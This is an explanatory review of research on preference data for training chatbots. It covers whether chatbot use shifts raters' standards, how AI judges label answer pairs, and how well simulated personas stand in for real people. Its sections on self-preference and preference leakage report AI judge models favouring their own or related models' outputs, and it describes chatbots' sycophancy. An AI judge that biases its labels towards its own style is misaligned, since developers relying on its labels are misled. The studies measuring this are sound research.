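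People also favour things they would be unlikely to ask for. In the 2025 session, participants compared four models without knowing which was which. Each extra 100 characters in a model's opening reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant chose it. More sycophantic conversations got higher ratings even after the researchers adjusted for length. The model that participants rated highest was often not the one they wrote to first or most. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) describes a similar mismatch. Readers preferred the clarity and excitement of scientific texts that a language model had improved, but some of the same readers expressed negative attitudes to such writing.

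In *PRISM-X*, participants in 2025 still favoured the two models, out of four, that had been trained on their 2023 ratings. They chose the model tuned to their own ratings 31.8% of the time and the one trained on everyone's ratings 28.5% of the time, against 22.0% for the original model. Their tastes had not reversed, but may have grown stronger or weaker, since the two tuned models wrote longer replies, which accounted for much of their advantage.

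The 2023 and 2025 ratings can't show whether chatbot use changed participants' standards, because participants judged different answers in the two years. In 2023, the researchers told the models to keep replies under 50 words. The panel also had no group that stayed away from chatbots, so even a clear change could have had other causes.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

The closest evidence on changing standards comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for a winner, a tie or "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed.

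For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough early and late votes for a direct comparison, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Harder prompts could explain some of the rise, but the share also rose on easy English prompts, by 1.30 points a month.

Changes in who was voting do not explain the rise in rejections either. When Chen and colleagues compared the same voter's verdicts on the same pair of models at least a month apart, rejections rose by 2.30 points a month. Newcomers were also stricter the later they joined, with rejections on their first recorded vote rising by 1.25 points per month. The study identified voters by internet address, so one "voter" may be a household or an office.

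Choices between the two answers barely changed. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend, while rejections rose by about 14 points over seven and a half months. In preference data, a standard that rises equally for both answers cancels in r(A) − r(B), just as a shared stance does. But a label such as "acceptable" required a better answer in 2024 than in 2023. Chen and colleagues could remove most of this drift from one model's results by measuring it on other unchanged models over the same months.

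The result is mixed evidence for the exposure hypothesis. If familiarity simply made chatbot answers more appealing, voters should have become more favorable to the unchanged models. But they may have adopted the style of newer chatbots as their standard and rejected the older models for lacking it. A steady winning share can't rule that out, because it averages over thousands of prompts and doesn't separate style from quality. Arena's log records the length of every answer, so researchers could at least test whether voters' preference for long answers grew.

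It is also unclear from the votes why people became stricter. Chen and colleagues had no record of which chatbots voters used elsewhere, and the models on the site improved almost steadily over time, so anything else that grew steadily over those months could be responsible. Voters were no harsher in the vote right after seeing a strong model, so if exposure is the cause, it probably works slowly.

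### Minutes and weeks of use

Experiments can separate the effect of exposure to a chatbot from people's reasons for using one. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas in turn, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner wants to stay. For each one, participants wrote advice and then filled in a questionnaire about their values.

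Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of the 200 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the models to help people think without recommending anything. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Those who had chatted gave more weight than the readers did to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to social ones. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot, the difference had shrunk to almost nothing.

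Raters who chat with a model during a labelling session might therefore judge value-laden answers differently for a few minutes. But a shift that disappears by the next task is too brief to count as a change in standards, and the questionnaire measured people's own values, not their idea of a good reply. The chat also took longer than reading the summary, so some of the shift may come from spending more time on the dilemma.

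Changes can last longer when people use chatbots for longer. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report a study with OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Participants were asked separately whether they would choose AI and whether they would choose a human to discuss personal issues with, so they could choose both. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

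Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so the overall rise could partly reflect something else that happened that month. The stronger evidence comes from the topics, which the researchers assigned at random:

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, day 1 | Would choose AI, day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

People who talked to ChatGPT about personal matters became more willing to do so again, but people who discussed other things with it did not. If raters' standards work the same way, someone who uses a chatbot only for programming might acquire new expectations about code but not about messages to a sister. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, Shi and colleagues excluded those who used the chatbot too little or missed too many surveys, which may have removed people who disliked it. They also asked participants whom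 they would talk to, not which of two answers was better.

Another four-week trial comes closer to testing the hypothesis because it varied the chatbot's style. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of a Llama model to make five versions, with replies ranging from cold and formal to warm and friendship-seeking. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to have short conversations with one version every weekday.

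At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen by about as much. The exposure hypothesis predicts the rise but not the fall. People seem to have tired of the warm style, which they had liked at first. They rated the two styles about equally helpful throughout.

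Each person rated only the version they were using, so the trial can't show whether the cold group would also have preferred a formal answer from another chatbot. But it suggests that labels from a first session overstate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot later.

### Tastes in existing labels

Raters reward some chatbot habits, but not necessarily because they have been exposed to chatbots. Developers trained chatbots on earlier raters' choices, so these habits partly reflect what people already liked.

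In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared the vocabulary of two versions of Llama, one from before training on human feedback and one from after, by having them continue about 10,000 scientific abstracts. The later version used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often and "underscore" almost 30 times as often. The researchers then made 30 pairs of abstracts that matched in content and length but differed in how many of these overused words they contained, and recruited 400 people to choose between them. Most participants lived in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters there and elsewhere in the Global South.

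Raters preferred the versions with more of the chatbot's characteristic words 52.4% of the time. Training could amplify even this small preference. In the idealised formula from earlier, with λ at 0.1, it would multiply the odds of that style by about 2.6.

The lean is less certain than the headline test suggests, because that test treated all 4,039 ratings as independent even though each person supplied up to 20 of them. The researchers' second model allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 55%, a range that includes an even split.

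Raters also showed signs of a backlash against the word "nuanced". They chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained the word, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. People may have learned to associate "nuanced" with chatbots, but Juzek and Ward noticed the pattern only afterwards and did not measure how much their participants used chatbots. They suggest other reasons why raters might like such words, including age, dialect and quick reading, where raters mistake an impressive word for quality.

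Raters tend to slightly prefer answers that sound less human. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, scored answers by how much more probability a small language model assigned them after "he said" or "she said" than after "it said". In five preference datasets, the preferred answers scored lower on average. The gap was largest in PRISM, at about 4%, although people preferred more human-sounding replies to greetings. Cheng and colleagues also tested the preference directly by training a model to sound less human, but this evidence was weaker. People chose its answers 40% of the time and the original model's 36%, a difference that could be due to chance.

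One of the five datasets, HH-RLHF, predates ChatGPT, so mass chatbot use can't have created the preference there, although its raters had talked to Anthropic's models as part of the job. In PRISM, taste for human-like language did not differ significantly between people who were familiar with language models and people who were not. This is one of the few comparisons of experienced and inexperienced users based on actual preference labels. It doesn't support the exposure hypothesis, but it has the same weakness as any comparison made at a single point in time.

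This result is hard to compare with *PRISM-X*, in which some of the same people gave higher ratings in 2025 to models that acted like a friend. Their taste may have changed in two years, but the two studies also measured different traits in answers from different models, and only Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. No study appears to have had people judge the same pairs of answers before and after chatbots became common in late 2022.

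### An experiment on style

A cheap first step would be to ask returning PRISM participants to rerate the answers they scored in 2023. That would show whether their tastes had changed, but not why. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could identify a cause by exposing people to stronger or weaker AI, then having everyone rate the same saved pairs of answers. Testing the exposure hypothesis requires varying the chatbot's style instead of its ability.

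1. Participants judge 40 saved pairs of answers without knowing where they came from. The answers in each pair say the same thing and differ in one feature, such as bullet points or a warning to consult a professional. Participants pick the better answer and also say whether each one is acceptable.
2. The researchers randomly assign them to one of two chatbots for four weeks. One writes long, bulleted, cautious replies and the other writes short, plain, direct ones, with the same accuracy. A third group gets no assigned chatbot.
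3. Everyone judges another 40 pairs at the end of the four weeks and again a month later, on prompts they have not discussed with the chatbot. The researchers swap the sets of pairs at random between participants, so that people judge every pair both before and after.

The effect of a chatbot's style is the difference between the changes in the two groups. If the share choosing bulleted answers rises from 50% to 58% among people with the bulleted chatbot, and from 50% to 52% among people with the plain one, the difference in style moved choices by six points. The shared two-point rise could come from practice or ordinary inconsistency. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) shows why the comparison matters. For some participants, a model trained on their answers from one session made more and more errors on their later answers.

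The group with no assigned chatbot would show which of the two chatbots had changed its users' choices. If that group's rate stays at 50%, the bulleted chatbot caused most of the difference. If it also rises to 58%, the bulleted chatbot had no effect and the plain one kept its users' rate from rising. A fall in the rate among people with the bulleted chatbot would suggest that they had tired of the style, as people did with the warm versions of Llama. A result in which all the groups accept fewer answers but choose between them as before would match the pattern on Chatbot Arena.

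Most participants would already have used chatbots for years and would probably keep using their own during the study. Both would shrink the measured effect, so a null result would be weak evidence of no effect unless the researchers also tracked that other use.

The experiment need not be very large. If changes in people's true preferences over four weeks have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, about 140 people with each chatbot would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect. Detecting a 2.4-point effect, the size of the lean in the vocabulary study, would take about 610 people with each chatbot, or roughly 1,800 including the third group. Kirk and colleagues recruited more than that for their four-week trial.

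## Comparisons of AI-made labels with human labels

AI feedback replaces a rater's choice with a language model's. The main argument for it is that a model matches a person's choice about as often as another person does. But two sources of labels can agree with people equally often and still train very different chatbots.

### How a model labels a pair

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), an early example of AI-made labels, a model judged which answer was less harmful according to a written list of principles. In 2023, RLAIF compared AI feedback with human feedback, AlpacaFarm used AI feedback to simulate human raters in research, and UltraFeedback applied it on a larger scale to answers from many models.

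Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, describe a newer version in detail. They had models write Chinese prompts on 724 university subjects, collected answers to each prompt from 65 models, and kept five that differed from one another. GPT-4 then judged every pair:

1. GPT-4 receives the prompt, two answers, and instructions to score each answer for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness.
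2. It scores the same pair again with the answers in the opposite order, because models often favour an answer for its position.
3. The software averages each answer's scores over both orders and all four criteria, and labels the answer with the higher average as preferred.
4. The developer trains on these labels exactly as on human ones, with a reward model or by direct preference optimisation.

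In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) extracted preferences more simply. They told the judge model to reply with only "A" or "B", read off the probability of each letter, and averaged each response's probability over both orders. A response that gets 70% when shown first and 40% when shown second averages 55%, so it is labeled as the preferred one.

An AI judge needs to see each pair of answers in both orders, because its verdict can depend on which answer comes first. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four families of open-weight models and found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the answers swapped places. Random error alone can't explain a rate above 50%, because if a judge picks its favourite with probability p each time, the two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Google's Gemma 2 reversed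 78.8% of its verdicts, so it was mostly following position. Averaging the two orders turns a reversed pair into a tie, which removes the position bias but leaves no information about which answer is better.

### The case for replacing raters

Supporters of AI feedback point first to its lower cost. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers. They estimated that human scoring would have cost $5,000 to $7,500, assuming three annotators per answer at $25 an hour. Jin and colleagues add that most open preference data is in English, and a model can label data in languages with few human labels. A model also doesn't get tired, and a developer can read and edit its instructions, whereas a human rater's standards are partly unstated.

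In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate attributes. Pairs of models agreed on which answer had more of an attribute 88% of the time, but on which was better overall only 74% of the time. For one question about home workouts, 19 judges split 11 to 8 on which answer was better, even though all 19 found the same answer more specific and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found the other one more insightful.

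The judges therefore disagreed largely because they gave the same qualities different weights. A written rubric names the qualities but usually leaves the weighting to the model. When Cao and colleagues gave one small model six criteria, its choices became more accurate, but its weights moved further from the target weights. *TaP* avoids this by having software weight its four criteria equally, but the researchers chose those equal weights, which may not match what users care about.

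### What agreement rates leave out

To check their labels, Jin and colleagues had three PhD students judge 300 of the pairs and compared the students' choices with those of six models.

| Who is compared | Range of agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 77–80% | 78% |
| A person and a model | 74–90% | 83% |
| Two models | 90–96% | 93% |

They conclude that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences. On these pairs, a model matched a person at least as well as another person would. But the prompts were academic, and the answers came from models of very different sizes, so many pairs probably had an obvious winner. In *JudgeProfile*, whose pairs came from 17 public sources, models matched the reference labels only 66% of the time, though some of those labels came from models or benchmarks. The models also agreed with one student 83–90% of the time but with another only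 74–80%. Because the three students had similar research interests, their labels don't show which members of the public the models would match.

Agreement between people is also a weak standard where tastes differ. Suppose every prompt has a long answer and a short one. On half the prompts, 80% of people prefer the long answer, and on the other half, 80% prefer the short one. The table compares three sources of labels.

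| Source of the label | Agreement with a random person | Long answer preferred | Labels for the less popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 68% | 50% | 20% |
| A model whose errors all favour long answers | 68% | 70% | 20% |
| A model that always picks the popular answer | 80% | 50% | 0% |

The model that leans towards long answers agrees with people just as often as another person does, but training a chatbot on its labels would make it write at length. The model that always picks the popular answer agrees with people 12 percentage points more often than they agree with each other, but it does so by leaving the minority's preferences out of its labels. For the two replies about the £400 loan, a model that always chose B would agree with a random rater 55% of the time, while two random raters would agree with each other 50.5% of the time. The dataset would record unanimous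 support for B even though 45% of people prefer A. A developer could ask the model to answer as various kinds of people would, but that helps only if it imitates them accurately.

AI judges can err consistently in one direction. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three experts on 75.3% of overall preferences, but all three judge models tested were systematically stricter than the experts on individual rubric items. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that judge models' ratings of wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with text length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings, which suggests that people are better at distinguishing long answers from wordy ones.

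Such leanings also differ between judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of four judge models favoured longer responses, and warns that choosing a judge by accuracy alone can hide these leanings.

The earlier panel studies showed that models share errors, so their 93% agreement with one another is weaker evidence than the same agreement among independent judges would be. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority label from 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The nine models were worth about two independent votes, while the same calculation for human annotators gave four to six. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

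Unanimity among judge models still helps to separate easy pairs from hard ones. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, compared labels from three judge models with human labels. When people reached a consensus, it matched the models' label on 77.4% of pairs where the models were unanimous and 57.9% of pairs where the models split. The sample was only 50 pairs of each kind.

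### Self-preference

A judge model shows self-preference when it favours text written by itself or by related models more than the quality of the text explains. Often choosing its own answers isn't enough to establish this, because a strong model's answers may be better.

Chen and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts with reference labels taken from a majority of three other models. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of a Llama model 52.3% of the time, while the reference labels favoured Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had, if anything, underrated its own answers. By this measure, small models overrated their own answers the most. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, favoured its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the reference labels did, compared with only 2.1 points for the version with 14 billion.

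The references also contain errors. On 100 pairs of Llama answers, they differed from the human annotators' choices on 26 pairs, even though the larger model's win rate was similar, at 66% according to the references and 63% according to the annotators.

A more serious problem is that a weak judge may choose its own bad answer simply because it can't tell which answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was the worse one and replaced it with another model's answer that had also lost to the same opponent. Only the extra votes that a judge gives its own answer, compared with the substitute, count as self-preference. The results for Qwen2.5 judges on everyday instructions were:

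| Judge's size (parameters) | Chance of voting for its own worse answer | Extra votes compared with the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest model chose almost at random, so it picked its own worse answer about half the time and picked the substitute just as often. Larger models made fewer mistakes, but more of those mistakes favoured their own text. Across all the experiments, this control removed about 90% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured. The remaining self-preference is real by this test, and it contradicts the earlier advice that larger judges are fairer.

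Size also predicts self-preference poorly among newer models. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 other models, and kept pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10. They counted how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when neither was its own. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat scored +31 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −23, meaning Claude tended to prefer other models' answers. Eight models had positive scores of at least 9 points, nine had negative scores, and three were near zero.

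A judge can score near zero without being fair. One of those three, the small Llama 3.2, almost never chose the same answer in both orders, so it had no stable preference to measure. Negative scores are also ambiguous, since GPT-5 and Gemini may have overrated Claude's answers. The mix of positive and negative scores could explain why *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference across ten judges after controlling for quality, even though individual judges varied widely.

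Awuni and colleagues found that AI judges also favored answers from other models in their own family. Answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from other judges, even though no model judged its own text. The estimate barely changed when the researchers controlled for which answer two human annotators preferred. Familiarity may be part of the cause, since judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The researchers didn't vary predictability experimentally, so something else could make the text both more predictable and more appealing.

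Changing the style of the answers or the question put to the judge weakens self-preference. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style, which cut self-preference in one version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters from 18.7 points to 7.2. Yang and colleagues had the judge choose a winner on each of relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding the overall winner. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average among the models with large biases.

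Self-preference, a judge model's bias toward its own style, does little harm when one model wrote both answers, because it favors both equally. It matters more in a dataset such as *TaP*, where GPT-4 was the judge and also wrote one of the five answers in each set. In four of the ten possible pairs in each set, GPT-4 compares its own answer with another model's.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also give inflated scores to a model trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They trained copies of a small model, Mistral 7B, each on 30,000 answers from one of three large models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3), then had those large models judge contests between the copies.

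The leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the leakage score is 20%. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%, equivalent to win rates of about 62% and 38%. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so leakage doesn't affect every pair of judges.

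The score depended on how closely the judge and the data's source were related, and on the kind of training:

| Relation or training method | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model wrote the answers and judged | 23.6% |
| Answers came from a model trained on the judge's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |
| Same model supplied only preference labels | 5.2% |

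The last row is the closest to AI feedback, because the students learned from human-written demonstrations and then from GPT-4o's or Gemini's choices between answers that other models had written. Training on a judge's choices caused much less leakage than training on its written answers, but still some. When students trained on answers, leakage rose with the share of answers that came from the judge, and Li and colleagues found no threshold below which it disappeared.

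The judges didn't seem to favour their students' answers because they recognised them, since they identified those answers about as accurately as if they had guessed. But a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time, so each student had picked up a distinct style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was smallest on mathematics and larger on writing and programming, where more than one answer can be good.

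Leakage complicates the evidence that AI feedback trains better chatbots. Jin and colleagues report that models trained on *TaP* outperformed models trained on Huozi-RLHF, a smaller Chinese dataset with human labels, but models did all the grading. Across the ten models they trained with reinforcement learning, the average advantage was 0.58 points on a ten-point scale when GPT-4o graded and 0.19 when DeepSeek-V3 did. GPT-4o belongs to the same family as the model that made the labels, so leakage could have contributed to this difference, but it may not explain all of it because DeepSeek-V3 also used a somewhat narrower range of scores. The two datasets also had different prompts and answers, so even the smaller advantage doesn't show that the AI's labels were better than people's.

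### Which judgments to hand over

The evidence best supports using models to label pairs in which one answer is plainly better and to answer narrow questions about what an answer contains. Using them to judge factual correctness is less reliable than it may seem. When two of the judges in *JudgeProfile* chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64% of the time. If a developer can run the code, check the sum or look up the claim, doing so is better than relying on a model's opinion.

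The case for AI-made labels is weak for questions of taste and value, and for any comparison in which the judge or a closely related model wrote one of the answers. In the Skywork experiments, a model working alone matched the checked labels less often on subjective pairs than on objective ones. Subjective pairs also lack an outside fact that could expose a shared bias, and a minority's preference on them isn't an error to correct.

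Cao and colleagues' results suggest a different division of work, in which models describe the answers and people decide which attributes matter. In 21 cases that had divided the models, seven human raters also agreed more often on the answers' attributes (93%) than on which answer was better (58%). When the researchers kept each model's attribute judgments and learned new weights from the reference labels, average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. On the three datasets where they varied the number of labels, 128 to 256 labels were enough for most of the gain.

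For the loan question, a model could record that A contains a message the user can send and that B is more sympathetic. Human labels would then determine how much each of these differences counts.

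## Comparisons of simulated people with the people they stand for

Developers use simulated personas to try to recover the minority views that a single AI judge leaves out. They ask a language model to answer as each of hundreds or thousands of different people. For the two replies about the £400 loan, a good set of personas would choose A 45% of the time, and the votes for A would come from personas representing the kinds of people who actually prefer a ready-made message.

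The main attraction of simulated people is their lower cost. In slides on simulated respondents, Kristina Gligorić, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, puts the price of a four-week survey at $20,000. Participants in *PRISM-X* earned £12 an hour for sessions of about 52 minutes, so paying 530 of them cost roughly £5,500. Once a developer has written descriptions of the 530 participants, a model can simulate them again whenever there are new candidate responses to compare.

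### Building a persona

Early personas relied on demographics. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short backstories based on respondents to the American National Election Studies. According to the review *AI-generated survey data*, the simulated votes correlated with the real ones at 0.90–0.94, but the method failed for political independents. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT the characteristics of real respondents to the same survey and asked it for ratings of warmth towards various groups. They then checked whether traits such as party or age predicted those ratings as they do in people. The review reports that 48% of the estimated relationships were wrong, some in the opposite direction.

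Later personas contain more information about each person. A developer can add a written statement of values, hundreds of past survey answers, or the transcript of a long interview. PersonaJudge, from July 2026, uses the person's past judgments. These are the most direct evidence for a preference dataset, because someone's earlier choices between chatbot replies show their taste in replies, while their age and education are only indirect evidence of it.

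A persona modelled on one real person is often called a digital twin. Researchers can compare a twin's answers with that person's, whereas they can check invented personas only against group totals.

### GPT-4o in the place of 497 people

Kirk and colleagues built a simulated twin of each *PRISM-X* participant, allowing the closest comparison so far on judgments of chatbots. The participants had talked with four versions of Llama: the original, one trained on everyone's ratings, one tuned to the participant's own ratings, and one whose prompt described the participant. Each person completed up to four rounds, covering a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing, and ranked the four models after each round.

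To simulate each participant, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o the person's demographics, their description of how an AI system should behave, and their account of their own values. One version of the simulator read the participant's four real conversations and ranked them. The other received only the topic instructions, held its own conversations with the four models, and then ranked those. After the researchers dropped rounds with technical errors, 1,855 rounds from 497 people remained.

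Both simulators recovered the models' overall standing. The researchers estimated each model's strength with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula from pairs to rankings. Strengths estimated from simulated rankings correlated with those from human rankings at 0.99 for the simulator that read the transcripts and 0.98 for the one that held its own conversations. These correlations are based on only four models, and the simulator that read the transcripts swapped the top two.

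To compare individual rankings, the researchers used Kendall's τ (tau). Four models form six pairs. If C is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders, then:

τ = (C − D) / 6

Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and random rankings average 0. If a simulator matches a participant's ranking of four models except for swapping the top two, five pairs agree and one doesn't, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

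The researchers also measured self-consistency. Participants had ranked the four conversations and rated each out of 100, so the researchers turned the ratings into a second ranking and compared it with the first. The last row of the table shows τ converted into the share of pairs in the same order, assuming no ties.

| | Simulator that read the transcripts | Simulator with its own conversations | The person's own consistency | Chance |
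|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same favourite model | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% | 25% |
| Kendall's τ | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Pairs in the same order | 61% | 56% | 79% | 50% |

If these rankings became pairwise preference labels, about four in ten labels from the better simulator would contradict the person it was playing.

Self-consistency is a useful but not strict ceiling on a simulator's accuracy, because both of a person's rankings contain errors. If each ranking independently orders a pair correctly with probability q, the two agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 79% implies q is about 0.88, so a simulator that perfectly predicted a participant's true preferences could match about 88% of the pairs in either ranking. The participants also gave both rankings in one sitting, and would probably agree with themselves less after a month.

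Chance is also an easy baseline to beat. The odds that Kirk and colleagues report imply that people ranked the individually tuned model, the most popular one, first in about a third of rounds. Always naming that model as the favourite would have matched participants about as often as the simulator that held its own conversations did. Giving everyone the same ranking, from most to least popular, would have scored a τ of roughly 0.2, close to that of the better simulator. The better simulator did pick participants' favourites about seven points more often than always naming the most popular model would have, but reading the transcripts might also have helped a judge with no persona.

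Some of the errors came from the order of presentation. The researchers shuffled the models, so each position should have won 25% of the time. People chose the last position 28.6% of the time and the others 23–24%. The simulator that read the transcripts chose the first position 33.8% of the time and the last 15.0%. The simulator that held its own conversations chose them 44.9% and 7.2% of the time. Shuffling spreads this bias evenly over the four models, so the bias has little effect on their average standing, but it still produces wrong answers for individuals.

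In the text itself, people and simulators favoured length, specificity and sycophancy to about the same degree. The exception was a chatbot that behaved like a friend, which the simulator with its own conversations favoured less than people did.

### What the simulated people talked about

A developer could also have personas write the prompts, but in *PRISM-X* this narrowed the range of subjects. Simulated users kept returning to general policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work. Only real people raised abortion, the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, or British immigration, and only they mentioned events that happened after GPT-4o's training data ended. Kirk and colleagues suggest that safety training makes a model avoid starting conversations about sensitive subjects, whatever its persona.

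Simulated users were also far more alike than real users were. The difference was largest in conversations about emotional wellbeing, which varied most among real users. A dataset built on these simulated prompts would therefore contain little about the problems people bring to a chatbot when they are distressed.

The style differed too. A language model scored users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits:

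| Trait | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, informal writing | 7.28 | 2.27 |
| Sycophancy towards the chatbot | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the chatbot as a friend | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Repeating details of their own profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |

The chatbots' replies to simulated users scored 1.25 points higher for taking clear positions and 0.41 points higher for sycophancy than their replies to real users. When a real user became more flattering, the chatbot tended to flatter more in its next reply, but when a simulated user did so, it tended to flatter less. Simulated conversations could therefore hide a tendency for chatbots and real users to encourage each other's flattery.

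GPT-4o was already an old model when these results appeared, and the profiles dated from 2023. Kirk and colleagues call their simulator widely used but fairly naive, and point to newer methods that train a model specifically to imitate users.

### Digital twins in opinion polls

For the September 2026 Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues built digital twins from profile information and tested whether they could reproduce the results of large, high-quality polls. The twins did poorly, especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. According to the report's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, the twins also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

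Earlier in 2026, Pew Research Center wrote that simulations understate disagreement in public opinion. They can do this and still exaggerate differences between groups. If every simulated Republican gives one answer and every simulated Democrat gives another, the simulation overstates the gap between the parties and omits the disagreement within each party.

Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, has measured such errors. In its first test, simulated samples came within four percentage points of the true result on frequently asked political questions (Morris and Leff, *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, 2026). Within subgroups, the average error was 10 points, and it reached 30 for the smallest groups. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that one commercial-style system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President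 Trump but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Newer models did not fix this. Verasight has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its results are consistent with Pew's.

The gap between familiar and unfamiliar questions matters for preference data. A model's training data may include dozens of polls on a president's approval, so the model can give the right total without simulating anyone. But the data won't contain polls on which of two replies about a £400 loan people prefer.

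### How much the details help

A longer description of a person does not necessarily make the simulation accurate. Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built each person's simulated twin from more than 500 of that person's past answers. Across 19 preregistered studies and 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was only 0.20.

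InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news article about the study, reports a comparison between the full profiles, which ran to about 128,000 characters, and shorter descriptions.

| What GPT-4.1 received | Accuracy, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Full profile | 0.748 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 |

The model achieved almost nine tenths of its improvement over random answers without any personal information. It could do well by giving the answer most people give. Correlation is a better test of whether a twin captures what is particular about its person, and the full profile raised it slightly, from 0.145 to 0.197. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the differences between people that the twins accounted for, which rose from about 2% to 4%.

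The twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political and religious views. A developer who used twins to represent people missing from a pool of raters could therefore get the least accurate results for some of those people.

Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, used GPT-4.1 to simulate participants in 29 real tests in which companies had asked people to pick the best of several designs, such as app screens or illustrations. The tests included 78 choices and 2,073 participants. GPT-4.1 received the same images and instructions, usually with a description of the whole audience's ages, education and personalities, and generated answers for up to 20 participants at a time.

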